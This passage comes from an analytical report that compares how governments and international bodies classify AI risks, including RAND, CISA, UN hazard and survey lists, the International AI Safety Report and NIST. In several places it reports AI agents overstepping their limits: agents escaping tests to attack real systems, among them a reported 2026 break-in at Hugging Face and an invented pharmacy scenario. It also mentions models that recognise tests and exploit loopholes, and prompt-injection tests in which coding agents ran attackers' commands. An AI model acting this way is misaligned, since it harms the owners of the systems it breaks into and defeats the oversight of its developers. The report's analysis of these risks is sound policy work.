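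That gap matters because Willis and colleagues recommend that countries develop plans and strategies once adequate evidence supports an assessment. Where the evidence is weak, they recommend research and planning methods suited to uncertainty. This protects governments from spending heavily on an imaginary scenario, but it could leave them without a recovery plan if good evidence comes only from the disaster. Assumptions like those behind the British pandemic scenario could support at least a basic AI plan, such as one for restoring communications and payments after engineers have to shut down a widely used AI system.

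RAND wrote the assessment to help FEMA respond to the Act. It is unclear what FEMA has done with the AI findings or whether the government has commissioned an update, and the 2024 judgement about missing evidence is becoming outdated. The incidents of 2026 provide some evidence that AI agents can leave a test and attack real systems, but little about the chance of harm on the scale of a world war, so the deep uncertainty remains.

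In later RAND work, Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) consulted 24 American experts for *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*. They used a Delphi study, in which experts answer questions over several rounds and can revise their views after seeing the group's answers. The paper names cyber attacks, the misuse of biological weapons and loss of human control as examples of catastrophic harm. The study's purpose was to find promising laws and policies, so it is not a new edition of the 2024 assessment.

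### Three ways for AI to cause a blackout

Companies own much of the equipment that supplies Americans with electricity, water and communications. In April 2024 the Department of Homeland Security and its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued guidelines to help these companies know what to check. The guidelines divide AI risks into attacks using AI, attacks on AI systems, and failures in the design or use of AI. They follow the structure of a general AI risk framework from NIST, the American standards institute.

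A hypothetical electricity company can illustrate the categories. On a very hot afternoon, its customers need 10,000 megawatts of power, but only 9,500 are available. To protect the rest of the network, engineers have to disconnect customers who are using 500 megawatts, or about 200,000 homes at 2.5 kilowatts each.

In an attack using AI, the company had arranged enough power, but criminals used a chatbot to write convincing emails to its staff. An engineer opened one, and a program the criminals also wrote with AI shut down a 500-megawatt power station. This could happen even if the company used no AI itself. Its best protections are ordinary security measures, such as separating the control systems from office email and requiring a second person to approve dangerous commands.

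In an attack on an AI system, the company itself uses AI, here to forecast demand, and someone alters the temperature readings that go into the forecast. The false readings indicate a mild day, so the system predicts demand of 9,000 megawatts and staff arrange 9,500 to leave a margin. Email security would not stop this attack if the false readings came from a weather supplier. The company would have to check the data against another source and control who can change the system.

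In a failure of design or use, nobody interferes with the system. It learned from past summers, none of which was this hot, and again predicts 9,000 megawatts. Staff trust it because it has been right for years. The company could have prevented the blackout by testing the system on extreme temperatures, telling staff when to distrust it and keeping an older forecasting method as a backup.

The blackout is the same in each case, so the categories help mainly with prevention. Each kind of risk requires different repairs, often by different employees. A company can avoid some of these risks by not using AI for important decisions, but this does not protect it from criminals who use AI against it.

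The categories are harder to apply while an incident is happening. Altered readings and an unfamiliar heatwave both make the forecast too low, and control room staff may not know for days which was responsible. An incident can also fit more than one category. If criminals used AI to find that the forecasting system fails above a certain temperature, then fed it readings in that range, the resulting blackout would fit all three. A company that assigned each category to a separate team would need someone to look at the whole chain of events.

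An AI agent that escaped from its developer's test and entered the power company's computers would be even harder to classify. It looks like an attack using AI to the power company, although no person is attacking, and it is a failure of design or use for the developer. The developer can retrain the agent or shut it down, while the power company can only defend itself.

The department wrote the guidelines under President Biden's executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked on 20 January 2025. Three days later he ordered agencies to review what they had done under it. The revocation did not automatically cancel the guidelines, and because they were voluntary, companies can still use the three categories. It is unclear whether the department still regards the guidelines as its advice.

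### The same harms under each scheme

These American schemes overlap less than their shared subject suggests. The table below applies each scheme's wording to five invented cases, which the government has not classified itself.

| Case | Annual Threat Assessment, 2026 | Global catastrophic assessment, 2024 | Infrastructure guidelines, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China overtakes the United States in AI | Central concern of the AI entry | Not a catastrophe in itself | Outside their scope |
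| A foreign state uses AI to attack a power grid | Cyber section, which does not mention AI | Too small, unless it leads to a global disaster | Attack using AI |
| A faulty forecast causes a blackout | No heading | Too small | Failure of design or use |
| Terrorists use AI to start a pandemic | Weapons section, which does not mention AI | Both AI and pandemics | Covered only where it affects essential services |
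| AI systems take power away from humanity | A general warning about human control | AI as a direct cause | At most a failure in a company's own systems |

The three differ in large part because they are written for different readers. An intelligence chief needs to know what China is doing, but an engineer at a power company who is testing a forecasting system has little use for that information. None of the three has a clear place for AI's slow effects on jobs, which British officials include in their chronic risk entry, although RAND's category of economic disruption could include an extreme version.

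The omission of national accidents is harder to excuse. Suppose 40 electricity companies buy the same forecasting system, and a faulty update makes it underestimate demand across half the country during a heatwave. Hospitals run short of fuel for their generators and some people die. ODNI's assessment has no heading for this accident because no foreign state or criminal caused it. The accident is also far too small for a list of threats to civilisation. The infrastructure guidelines would help each company test its own copy, but one company can't easily see how many others depend on the same supplier.

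Someone who looks at risks across the whole country would have to find that shared weakness and plan for a failure there. The British register's entry on digital resilience failure, which draws on the CrowdStrike outage, comes closer to providing a scenario for that planning.

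## Global lists: the UN hazard profiles and two surveys of global risks

International bodies also compile lists of dangers for many countries. A UN list of hazards, from floods to wars, has no entry for AI. In two surveys, one by the World Economic Forum and one by the UN, people assess global risks. Each survey has one AI entry, but the two entries cover slightly different things. AI's rank therefore depends on how the organisers divided risks into entries, as well as on how dangerous people think AI is.

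### The UN's list of hazards

The Sendai Framework, a 2015 UN agreement on reducing disaster damage, covers both natural and human-made hazards. When countries adopted it, they had no standard list of those hazards. The UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR) and the International Science Council (ISC), a federation of scientific organisations, have since written one. The current version is *Hazard Information Profiles* (2025). Each profile defines a hazard, describes its causes and effects, and explains how people monitor and manage it. The profiles give countries a shared vocabulary, so two countries can record the same kind of storm under the same name. They are not a risk register, because they have no likelihood scores, worst-case scenarios or owners.

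The list has eight types of hazard:

| Type | Number of hazards | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Hydrological and meteorological | 53 | Drought, tsunami |
| Extraterrestrial | 10 | Solar flare, meteorite impact |
| Geological | 25 | Earthquake, sinkhole |
| Environmental | 24 | Wildfires, sea level rise |
| Chemical | 27 | Asbestos, ammonium nitrate |
| Biological | 83 | Cholera, locusts |
| Technological | 50 | Dam failure, malware |
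| Societal | 9 | Civil unrest, financial shock |

The original list included only hazards that could affect a community, that had a measurable place and time, and for which people could take measures both before and after the event. UNDRR and ISC left out chains of several hazards, underlying causes of disasters such as climate change, and complex human activities that they could not reduce to one or a few hazards.

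The 2021 version had 302 hazards. For the 2025 version, the experts added a few, including space debris and the Marburg virus, but merged many more. Tsunamis, for example, had four profiles, depending on whether an earthquake, a volcano or something else set them off. UNDRR and ISC combined these because a tsunami has the same characteristics and effects whatever causes it.

The new total is 281 in UNDRR's *Hazard definition and classification review* (2025), but 282 in UNDRR and ISC's press release *From heatwaves to cyber threats* (2025) and in a copy of the full report marked "Preliminary – Corrections Pending". The figure to use is 281, because the complete list in IFRC's *Taxonomy*, a reference page from the international Red Cross and Red Crescent federation, has 281 entries. The 282 figure is probably an earlier count.

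### Where AI would fit among 281 hazards

None of the 281 hazards has AI in its name. The closest are seven "cyberhazards" among the technological hazards: malware, data breach, advanced persistent threat (a long and stealthy intrusion), denial of service, supply chain attack, cyberbullying and social engineering (tricking people into giving access or information).

These would cover many cases of AI misuse. Using AI to write ransomware would count as malware, and using it to imitate a manager's voice and get a password would count as social engineering. A pathogen that terrorists designed with AI would fall under biological agents, in a different part of the list.

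Malfunctions are harder to classify. The 2021 list had a profile for misconfigured software and hardware, and another for systems that fail to work together. In 2025 UNDRR and ISC reorganised these and three other profiles into four new ones, all named after attacks or methods of attack. If a faulty AI controller blacked out a city, officials could still record a power outage or a failure of critical infrastructure. But the list no longer includes faulty software as a separate hazard, which is surprising less than a year after the CrowdStrike outage.

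Some AI harms have no obvious place in the profiles. The nine societal hazards include armed conflict, violence and crowd crushes, but not disinformation or unemployment. No profile describes AI systems that escape human control, although a break-in by an AI agent into a company's computers could count as a data breach.

The criteria may explain why AI is missing. AI in general has no specific place or date, and it is a complex human activity that can lead to many different hazards. It resembles climate change, which UNDRR and ISC exclude even though they list the heatwaves and floods that climate change makes worse. The British government calls both AI and climate change chronic risks. UNDRR and ISC also merged tsunamis whatever their trigger, which counts against a separate AI profile.

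The decisions on chemical hazards, however, suggest that accidents with AI agents could get their own profile if there were enough of them, or a few very serious ones. Ammonium nitrate got its own profile in 2025 because of the number and scale of the explosions it had caused, while phosphine lost its profile because accidents with it tend to be much smaller. The new numbering system leaves room for additions, and UNDRR and ISC recommend that future reviews look for emerging hazards.

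However, those accidents may be hard to find in the records. UNDRR uses the hazard names in international databases of disaster losses. An official recording a blackout caused by an AI controller will probably enter it as a power outage. Unless the official adds a note, a researcher who later counts the power outages will not know which ones involved AI. Each profile also has a diagram of the hazards that can trigger the one it describes. Only hazards on the list can appear in the diagram, but the text of the profile can still mention AI among the causes.

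### AI in the World Economic Forum's survey

The World Economic Forum lists AI among its 33 global risks as "Adverse outcomes of AI technologies". In earlier editions, the Forum defined this as intended or unintended harm from advances in AI to individuals, businesses, ecosystems or economies. It has kept the concepts behind its risks broadly the same over the years.

That definition covers nearly every harm that people associate with AI, but many of those harms also have entries of their own. The list separately includes misinformation and disinformation, cyber insecurity, unemployment, armed conflict between or within states, and biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. Another entry covers the adverse outcomes of other frontier technologies, such as quantum computing. A respondent who worries about forged election videos could reasonably record that worry under AI, misinformation or both.

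For the 2026 report, the Forum collected answers between 12 August and 22 September 2025. It asked respondents to choose the one risk most likely to cause a global crisis in 2026, and ranked the risks by votes. It also asked them to rate the severity of each risk from 1 to 7, over two years and over ten, and ranked the risks by average score. British officials estimate likelihood separately for their register, but the Forum did not ask for a separate estimate over the two longer periods. A risk can therefore rank high over those periods because respondents think it would be severe, even if they don't think it is very probable.

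The World Economic Forum reports these ranks for AI and some related entries:

| Entry | Votes for 2026 | Severity over two years | Severity over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adverse outcomes of AI technologies | 8th | 30th | 5th |
| Misinformation and disinformation | 5th | 2nd | 4th |
| Cyber insecurity | 9th | 6th | 8th |
| State-based armed conflict | 2nd | 5th | Below 10th |
| Disruptions to critical infrastructure | Below 10th | 22nd | 23rd |

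AI ranks 8th for 2026 but 30th over two years, probably because the two questions were different. For 2026, respondents voted, and AI got 4% of the votes, or about 50 people out of 1,302. A small group with strong fears can put a risk in the top ten of such a vote, even if most other respondents consider it minor. For the two-year ranking, everyone rated every risk, so low scores counted as well.

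The World Economic Forum suggests two reasons why AI ranks 30th of 33 risks over two years. Respondents may consider the danger distant, or they may see it as part of more current risks such as armed conflict and misinformation. If the second is right, AI ranks low partly because the Forum listed its most immediate harms separately. But overlap is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the ten-year ranking has the same entries and AI comes 5th there, which the Forum says is the largest rise of any risk between the two periods. Respondents may have been thinking of forged videos and hacking when they rated AI over two years, and of dangers that have no other entry, such as loss of control, when they rated it over ten. Average scores can't confirm this. The scores also date from almost a year before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, an incident that may have made some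 of these dangers seem less distant.

Changes to the list also make it difficult to follow AI over time. In 2022 the highest-ranked technological risk over ten years was "Adverse tech advances", in 8th place, according to the World Economic Forum's *Global risks in 2026 and over the past 5 years* (2026). The Forum now has separate entries for AI and for other frontier technologies. AI's 5th place may mean that people have become more worried about it, or that they were always more worried about AI than about the other technologies in the old entry. Renaming an entry could also affect its rank. In 2025 the Forum renamed "Cyber espionage and warfare" as "Cyber insecurity", which sounds as if it includes ordinary crime, and in the same survey the entry joined the top ten risks for the coming year.

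### AI in the UN's survey

The UN started a similar survey in 2024. Its first *Global Risk Report* analysed 1,111 responses from 136 countries (United Nations, 2024). Official representatives of member states gave 83 of them. Risk experts and academics gave 39% of the responses, civil society organisations 35%, and businesses about 10%. Almost half of the respondents came from Europe and North America.

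The survey covers 28 risks, which the UN selected from more than 100 after reviewing over 40 existing risk reports. The AI entry is "Negative outcomes of AI and frontier technologies", so it also includes related technologies that the World Economic Forum lists separately. The UN defines this risk as intentional or unintentional harm to societies and ecosystems, and gives inequality, bias, conflict and misinformation as examples. But the survey also lists inequality, misinformation, large-scale war, cybersecurity breakdowns and the concentration of power through technology as separate risks. In 2024, misinformation ranked 3rd in importance, inequality 5th and AI 17th.

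The UN calculates a risk's importance by multiplying its likelihood by its severity, each rated from 1 to 7, so the maximum score is 49. Many of the scores were very close. AI scored 31.0, while the risk in 12th place scored 32.1 and the risk in 20th place scored 30.4. With slightly more than one extra point, AI would have moved up five places.

AI and frontier technologies moved up five places in the second edition, which the UN published on 15 September 2026. They came 12th, according to Segye Ilbo's *대규모 전쟁 위험, 2년 새 ‘급등’…임박도 16계단 올라 5위* (2026), a South Korean newspaper report. The UN describes this as a sharp rise in concern. However, the 2024 scores were so close that the change in rank does not measure how much opinion moved.

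Unlike the Forum, the UN also asks whether international institutions are ready for each risk. Respondents rate the institutions from 1 to 7 on their ability to identify the risk before it becomes serious, to make it less likely, and to limit the damage. These were the average ratings in 2024:

| Ability of institutions to | AI and frontier technologies | All 28 risks |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the risk | 4.2 | 4.7 |
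| Reduce its likelihood | 4.0 | 4.1 |
| Limit the damage | 4.1 | 4.1 |

Respondents mainly doubted that institutions would anticipate the dangers of AI. They thought institutions were not especially good at reducing and limiting those dangers, but about as good as they were with other risks. In 2026, AI ranked 24th of 28 risks for readiness, according to Xinhua's *Fear for major war grows sharply as imminent global risk* (2026). Cybersecurity breakdowns ranked 26th and the concentration of power through technology 22nd.

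These rankings are also approximate. In 2024 each respondent rated readiness for only five randomly assigned risks out of 28, so at most about 200 people rated readiness for AI. If their answers typically differed from the average by 1.5 points, the margin of error would be about 0.2 points either way. Fourteen other risks had overall readiness scores within that margin of AI's 4.1.

Listing a risk separately can help it get its own response. After the 2024 survey, the UN Secretary-General promised a task team on misinformation, which respondents had rated as very important and poorly prepared for. The report contained no similar commitment on AI, although the UN was already planning a scientific panel on it.

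### How the division of a list changes the ranking

A hypothetical survey shows how much the choice of entries matters. A hundred people vote for the danger they fear most from a list of war, floods, epidemics and AI, then rate the severity of each from 1 to 7. The next day the organisers replace the AI entry with three narrower ones, and the same people answer again with their opinions unchanged.

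| Entry | Votes | Average severity |
|---|---|---|
| War | 28 | 5.8 |
| Floods | 22 | 5.2 |
| Epidemics | 16 | 4.6 |
| AI, on the first day | 34 | 5.0 |
| AI-assisted cyber attacks, on the second day | 14 | 6.0 |
| AI-generated disinformation, on the second day | 12 | 5.4 |
| AI accidents, on the second day | 8 | 3.6 |

AI comes first in the vote on the first day, but on the second day its 34 votes are split among three entries, so war comes first and the AI entries come fourth, fifth and sixth.

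Splitting the AI entry affects the severity ranking differently. AI comes third on the first day, but on the second day AI-assisted cyber attacks come first and AI accidents come last. The broad entry had hidden how differently people felt about its parts. Floods fall from second place to fourth, although nobody has become less afraid of them.

The example assumes that people rate a broad entry at the average of its parts. They might instead think only of the worst part, or of whatever was in the news that week. Psychologists have also found that people can judge a danger differently once a list names its parts, so it is hard to predict how splitting an entry would affect a real survey.

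AI ranks 5th of 33 risks in the Forum's survey and 12th of 28 in the UN's, but this does not necessarily mean that the Forum's respondents fear AI more. The Forum ranks risks by their severity over ten years, while the UN ranks them by likelihood and severity together, and only the UN combines AI with other technologies.

No list would let either organisation avoid the problem. If the Forum combined AI, misinformation and cyber insecurity, the entry might attract more attention, but a government could not tell from it whether to hire security engineers or help voters recognise forged videos. If the Forum divided AI into ten entries, respondents would have more to rate and might know little about some of them, and readers could not see at a glance how much AI worried people overall.

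### What surveys of perception can show

The UN warns in its 2026 report that its rankings "measure perceptions of risk" (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN survey shows rising fears of major war*, 2026). The United Nations (2024) told people invited to the first survey that they needed no specialist knowledge of any particular risk. An expert on debt crises could therefore rate AI, but such answers can't replace an estimate from people who have studied the systems involved.

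The UN argues that perceptions matter because they influence which policies people support and what institutions do first. In 2024, survey respondents considered AI one of the ten most important risks in two of the seven regions: Eastern and South-Eastern Asia, and North Africa and Western Asia. allAfrica's *World Fears Major War More Than Any Other Global Risk* (2026) reports that AI-related risks had also entered the top ten in Europe and North America by 2026. A diplomat who wants to negotiate an agreement on AI could use these results to judge where support is growing.

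But changes in opinion may depend more on how much attention a risk gets than on how dangerous it is. Between the two UN surveys, new pandemics and other biological risks each fell eight places, Segye Ilbo reports. Covid-19 was two years further in the past, but viruses had not become less dangerous. According to the UN report, environmental risks that moved down the list are also less visible but not less dangerous, and allAfrica adds that issues that get less attention often lose funding. AI's rise could come from more frequent news about AI, a real increase in danger, or both.

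The rankings also can't be used to tell which AI threat respondents had in mind. Two people may both give AI a 6 for severity, one because of unemployment and the other because of engineered diseases, and their scores are averaged as if they agreed. The Forum could find out more without changing its list, because its question about 2026 already lets respondents explain their choice in their own words. Its researchers could sort the roughly 50 explanations for AI by type of harm.

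## International scientific assessments: the AI Safety Report and the UN panel

The World Economic Forum and the UN surveyed opinions about AI, while two other international reports review the research. The *International AI Safety Report* groups risks by how the harm begins. The other report, by a new UN panel of scientists, groups findings by area of life, such as health or the economy, and covers benefits as well as risks. Neither report scores risks as a risk register does.

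### Who writes the two assessments

Governments commissioned the Safety Report at an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs it. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published the second full edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, in February 2026. More than 30 countries and international organisations, including China, the EU and the UN, nominated advisers, who commented on the content but did not control it. The United States is not on the list of nominating countries. AI companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic also reviewed drafts. Britain's AI Security Institute and Mila, a research institute in Quebec, provide the secretariat.

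The UN General Assembly created the other body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in 2025. It has 40 members from all five UN regional groups, whom the UN selected from more than 2,600 candidates, according to eWeek's *UN Scientists Warn AI Could Cause ‘Catastrophic Harm’*. They serve for three years and do not represent their governments. The panel first met in March 2026 and published its first assessment, the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), on 1 July. The conclusions are the panel's own, not official UN positions.

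Both teams review existing research and leave policy recommendations to others. They are not fully independent of each other. Bengio also co-chairs the UN panel, with the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, and two of the Safety Report's senior advisers are members. The panel cites the Safety Report for several of its warnings. Agreement between the two assessments therefore does not necessarily mean that separate groups of scientists reached the same conclusion from different evidence.

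### Malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks

Bengio and colleagues divide the risks of general-purpose AI into three categories, which match the pathways of misuse, malfunction and societal harm under slightly different names:

| Category | Risks in the 2026 edition |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | AI-generated content and criminal activity; influence and manipulation; cyber attacks; biological and chemical risks |
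| Malfunctions | Reliability problems; loss of control |
| Systemic risks | Effects on the labour market; risks to human autonomy |

Human autonomy here means people's ability to make informed choices and act on them. A doctor who accepts an AI system's diagnosis without checking it gives up a little of that ability, even if the diagnosis is right. EU law uses "systemic risk" differently, to mean large-scale harm from the most capable AI models.

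The three categories go back to an interim edition that 75 experts helped write in 2024. That edition also had a group of factors that could worsen many risks at once, such as competition between developers. The first full edition, in January 2025, kept the three categories and listed six systemic risks: effects on jobs, the gap between countries in AI research, dependence on a few companies, environmental damage, loss of privacy and breach of copyright. It classified bias as a malfunction.

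The 2026 AI Safety Report narrowed its scope to "emerging risks", which arise from the most advanced abilities of AI. It dropped bias, the environment, privacy and copyright, and its part on systemic risks no longer had sections on the research gap or dependence on a few companies. Human autonomy got its own section. Bengio and colleagues say they narrowed the scope because a careful review is especially useful where the science is most uncertain, and because the UN panel was going to examine the wider effects. The governments at Bletchley Park had also singled out misuse, control and cybersecurity as dangers of the most advanced systems.

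The category names stayed the same while their contents shrank, which makes the editions hard to compare. Bias was dropped, though a biased hiring program did no less harm in 2026 than in 2025. The 2026 edition says another report covers such problems, which helps readers who see both. But a government that copied only the 2026 categories into its own risk list would leave out bias, privacy, copyright and energy use, all of which the British entry on AI includes.

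### One cyber attack with two causes

Suppose a company delivers medicines to 600 pharmacies, and its ordering system has an unnoticed flaw. A criminal gang uses an AI model to find the flaw and write a program to exploit it. The gang copies the customer records and deletes the orders, and the pharmacies receive no medicines for four days. The Safety Report's scheme classifies this as malicious use, under cyber attacks.

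In a second version, without the gang, the firm that makes the ordering software tells an AI agent to find as many flaws as it can in a test copy. The agent finds the same flaw, discovers it can reach the delivery company's real system over the internet, and breaks in to confirm the flaw works there too, deleting the orders in the process. The pharmacies again go four days without medicines, but this time the cause is a malfunction.

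The kind of malfunction is less obvious. Bengio and colleagues use "loss of control" only for AI systems that operate outside anyone's control with "no clear path to regaining control". If the software firm can shut the agent down within an hour, the break-in is a reliability failure, however much damage it does. If the agent has copied itself to computers that the firm can't find, the break-in may be a case of loss of control.

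Sorting by cause helps with prevention. In the first version, the company that runs the AI model might recognise the requests as malicious and close the gang's account. In the second, there is no malicious request, so the software firm has to restrict what its agent can reach and monitor what it does. As with the American blackout examples, the cause matters less for the response, because in both cases the pharmacies need spare stock and a way to order by telephone.

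The 2026 AI Safety Report identified no known case of an AI system carrying out a real attack from start to finish by itself. The closest case it describes is from November 2025, when a developer reported that an attacker had automated 80–90% of an intrusion, with people making the critical decisions. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, so the second version of the pharmacy attack is no longer far-fetched.

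Some cases have more than one kind of cause. For example, a saboteur could tamper with an AI system during development so that it fails when it receives a certain signal. The saboteur intends the harm, but a malfunction causes it. Bengio and colleagues discuss tampering alongside cyber attacks and mention it again under reliability.

Manipulation is even harder to classify. The AI Safety Report lists it under malicious use, but also describes companion chatbots that encourage dangerous behaviour although nobody designed them to. Their developers wanted people to keep talking, and the chatbots learned to reinforce harmful beliefs. The report acknowledges that much of its evidence on manipulation also applies to other risks. This overlap causes few problems in a report, where one chapter can refer to another, but government departments that divided the categories between them would have to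 agree on who deals with the chatbots.

### Seven areas of life

The General Assembly asked the UN panel to assess opportunities, risks and impacts, so a list of harms would not have been enough. The United Nations panel arranges its findings in seven domains. The examples below come from its report:

| Domain | A benefit | A risk or problem |
|---|---|---|
| AI science, advances and trajectories | Models that can reason about hard problems | Models that recognise when someone is testing them |
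| Science, health, education and agriculture | Earlier screening for disease | Students who complete exercises with a chatbot but learn less |
| Economy | Faster work on well-defined tasks | Fewer jobs for some young workers |
| Security, systems and environment | Finding software flaws so that people can repair them | Cyber attacks, loss of control and rising water use |
| Human rights, information and democracy | Easier access to information | Forged recordings of politicians |
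| Culture, individual flourishing, autonomy and child safety | Less loneliness in the short term | Emotional dependence and sexual abuse images |
| Management, governance and reliability | None, since the domain is about managing AI | Too little oversight of AI agents |

This arrangement lets a reader see the good and bad effects of the same product together. In an experiment with nearly a thousand secondary school students in Türkiye, an ordinary chatbot improved performance in mathematics practice by 48%, while a tutoring system that gave hints and guided students step by step improved it by 127%. In a later assessment, the students who had relied on the ordinary chatbot did worse than those who had practised without AI, but the tutoring system reduced this harm. An education minister can conclude that the design of the software matters a great deal. In a list of AI risks, the experiment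 might appear only as evidence that chatbots weaken learning.

The disadvantage is that misuse is split across several domains. AI-assisted cyber attacks come under security, forged election recordings under democracy, and AI-generated images of child abuse under child safety. The panel places loss of control mainly under security, which also includes electronic waste, but discusses it again under governance because reliable methods of controlling highly autonomous systems do not yet exist. Both versions of the pharmacy attack would therefore fall under security.

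The panel argues that weak security and badly behaved AI make each other worse, which is a reason to keep them together. It cites tests in which attackers hid instructions in documents that AI coding agents would read. In up to 84% of attempts, the agents ran the attackers' commands. This kind of break-in requires both a person who means harm and an agent that follows the wrong instructions, so specialists in only one of these problems could miss the other.

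The report's seven domains leave out autonomous weapons and other military uses of AI because the General Assembly restricted the panel to civilian matters. A country that used the domains as a checklist would have to add the military risks itself.

The balance between benefits and dangers is also open to question. The panel uses "balanced" to mean judging the evidence without leaning towards optimism or pessimism, which does not require giving benefits and dangers equal space. Even so, news coverage of the launch concentrated on catastrophe. The Straits Times' *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* quotes Bengio as saying that science cannot guarantee that AI will not cause catastrophic harm, "either on its own or due to malicious users".

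The lack of a guarantee proves little by itself, because nobody can guarantee that a chemical factory will never explode either. The panel's more detailed argument is better. Engineers know how chemical factories fail, and inspectors can visit them, whereas AI companies largely design their own safety tests and choose which results governments see. Bengio's sentence also combines malicious users and AI acting on its own, two dangers for which the evidence is very different.

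### How strong the evidence is

The Safety Report assesses the evidence for each risk separately. The table below summarises what Bengio and colleagues found:

| Risk | What researchers have found | What they do not know |
|---|---|---|
| Scams and fake intimate images | Many documented cases | How common and how severe the harm is |
| Manipulation | AI changes people's opinions in experiments | How well this works in everyday life |
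| Cyber attacks | Criminals and state-backed groups use AI | Whether AI has made attacks more frequent or severe overall |
| Biological weapons | One model beat 94% of experts at solving problems with virus experiments | How far the need for equipment and materials still stops people |
| Loss of control | Models more often recognise tests and exploit loopholes in them | Whether such behaviour will lead to systems that nobody can stop |
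| Jobs | Less demand for junior staff in some occupations, such as writing | Whether new jobs will make up for those lost |

Filling these gaps requires different kinds of research. Better police records would show how common AI-assisted scams are, but not whether AI has increased cyber attacks, because a rise in reports may come from better detection. For biological weapons, researchers run "uplift studies", in which some people attempt a task with an AI model and others with only the internet. Asking volunteers to make a weapon would be unethical, so they do harmless substitute tasks, such as growing a safe bacterium. Early studies found little or no benefit from AI, but a more recent one found a substantial benefit. There are no cases of large-scale loss of control to count, so researchers rely on laboratory tests and theory.

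Even a well-measured effect may not apply everywhere. The UN panel cites a relative fall of about 15% in employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in AI-exposed occupations, but almost no effect in Denmark. It also warns that most research comes from rich countries and from uses of AI in English.

The panel says it can't yet draw confident conclusions about some subjects, and its examples include jobs, productivity, and the use of AI by private groups to make biological or chemical weapons. It doesn't include loss of control among the examples, although it claims elsewhere that this risk "grows significantly" as people give AI systems more freedom to act. That may well be true, since a system with access to more computers can do more damage. But nobody has measured how fast the risk is growing, and the panel could have acknowledged this uncertainty as plainly as it did for biological weapons.

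A general statement about "AI risk" can't convey these differences. The evidence of danger is strong for scams but not for a homemade virus. It is fair to call a permanent loss of control speculative, but not voice-cloning scams, which have already taken people's savings. Calling the evidence "moderate" overall would mislead people about both scams and loss of control. British officials give each score in their register a confidence rating, so a single AI score would have only one rating for all these risks.

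### The evidence dilemma

Both teams describe an "evidence dilemma". AI changes quickly, while evidence about its effects takes time to collect. If governments act before they have good evidence, they may adopt ineffective or harmful rules that can be hard to remove later. If they wait, AI may cause harm before the evidence arrives.

If a government responded to reports that criminals use AI to find software flaws by forbidding AI companies to answer questions about them, the rule would also stop defenders from getting that help. The UN panel reports that Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed about 20 to 30 security bugs a month in 2025 but 423 in April 2026, after it began to use more advanced AI models. A ban would have left many of those flaws in place. But if the government waited until researchers had established whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI, criminals might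 exploit the flaws in the meantime.

Evidence arrives slowly, partly because of how researchers obtain it. An uplift study needs volunteers, a laboratory and often legal advice, since publishing the results could help someone make a weapon. By the time the results appear, companies may have released better models. The Safety Report has the same problem, since its evidence ends in late 2025. Its finding that no AI system had carried out a complete attack alone was out of date within months of publication. The UN panel plans to publish short briefs between its annual reports, the next of which is due for a meeting in New York in May 2027, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* web page.

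More frequent reports will not remove the dilemma, because a tested model may behave differently once people use it. The United Nations panel therefore also recommends harder tests, research into what happens inside AI models, and monitoring after release. It calls the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable".

The dilemma leaves open when governments should act, since supporters of strict rules can cite the danger of waiting and opponents can cite the danger of acting early. One way forward is to agree in advance what evidence will be enough. Some AI companies have promised to add safeguards if tests show that a model has reached a specified ability. In 2025 Anthropic added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out that the model could give dangerous help with weapons, although its tests had not shown this. The UN panel objects that companies set these thresholds themselves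 and nobody outside checks them to a common standard.

Governments can also consider how easily they could reverse a decision. British officials, for example, could revise or withdraw an emergency scenario for AI as they learn more, so they need less certainty to write one than to ban a product. Waiting is riskier when a company is about to release a powerful model for anyone to download, because nobody can recall the copies if later research shows the model is dangerous.

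## Official lists written for AI alone: NIST, the European Union and China

The Safety Report and the UN panel explain AI risks to governments but don't require any action. NIST in the United States, the European Union and several Chinese agencies have written lists of AI risks for people who are supposed to act on them, mostly companies that build or use AI. A category on such a list can determine which tests a company runs before it releases a model. NIST's list is voluntary, the EU's list supports a law, and China has both a voluntary framework and binding rules.

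### NIST's twelve risks

NIST, the American standards agency, published a general framework for managing AI risks in January 2023 and added a supplement on generative AI in July 2024. The supplement, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), usually known as the Generative AI Profile, defines 12 risks that generative AI creates or makes worse. It also suggests a way to group them, partly borrowed from the interim edition of the Safety Report. The right-hand column of the table gives the groups as misuse, malfunction and societal harm.

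| Risk | What it covers | Group |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN information or capabilities | Help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Misuse |
| Confabulation | False statements that a system presents confidently | Malfunction |
| Dangerous, violent or hateful content | Threats, incitement, advice on self-harm | Malfunction |
| Data privacy | Leaks of personal information, or correct guesses at it | All three |
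| Environmental impacts | Energy use and emissions | Societal harm |
| Harmful bias or homogenization | Worse results for some groups, or outputs that are too alike | Malfunction |
| Human-AI configuration | Too much trust in AI, too little, or emotional attachment | Misuse |
| Information integrity | False information on a large scale, deliberate or not | Misuse |
| Information security | AI-assisted hacking, and attacks on AI systems | Misuse |
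| Intellectual property | Copied works and exposed trade secrets | Societal harm |
| Obscene, degrading or abusive content | Child abuse imagery, fake intimate images of adults | Misuse |
| Value chain and component integration | Untraceable or badly checked parts from other suppliers | Malfunction |

NIST named some risks after the harm, some after the thing in danger and some after the cause, so one incident can fall under several. Suppose a clinic buys a chatbot from a supplier that trained it on stolen patient records, and an attacker gets the chatbot to repeat some of them. This incident would fall under data privacy, information security and the value chain.

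The agency handles such overlaps with tags, so the clinic's chatbot doesn't have to be assigned to a single risk. Most of the profile consists of suggested actions, each with a code and the names of the risks it helps to manage. In action GV-1.3-003, for example, which comes from the "govern" part of the framework, NIST advises developers to plan, before they build a highly capable model, how they will keep testing it for dangerous knowledge about weapons and for hacking ability. This action is tagged with CBRN and information security. A company can look up a risk to find every action with its tag, or look up an action to see which risks it addresses.

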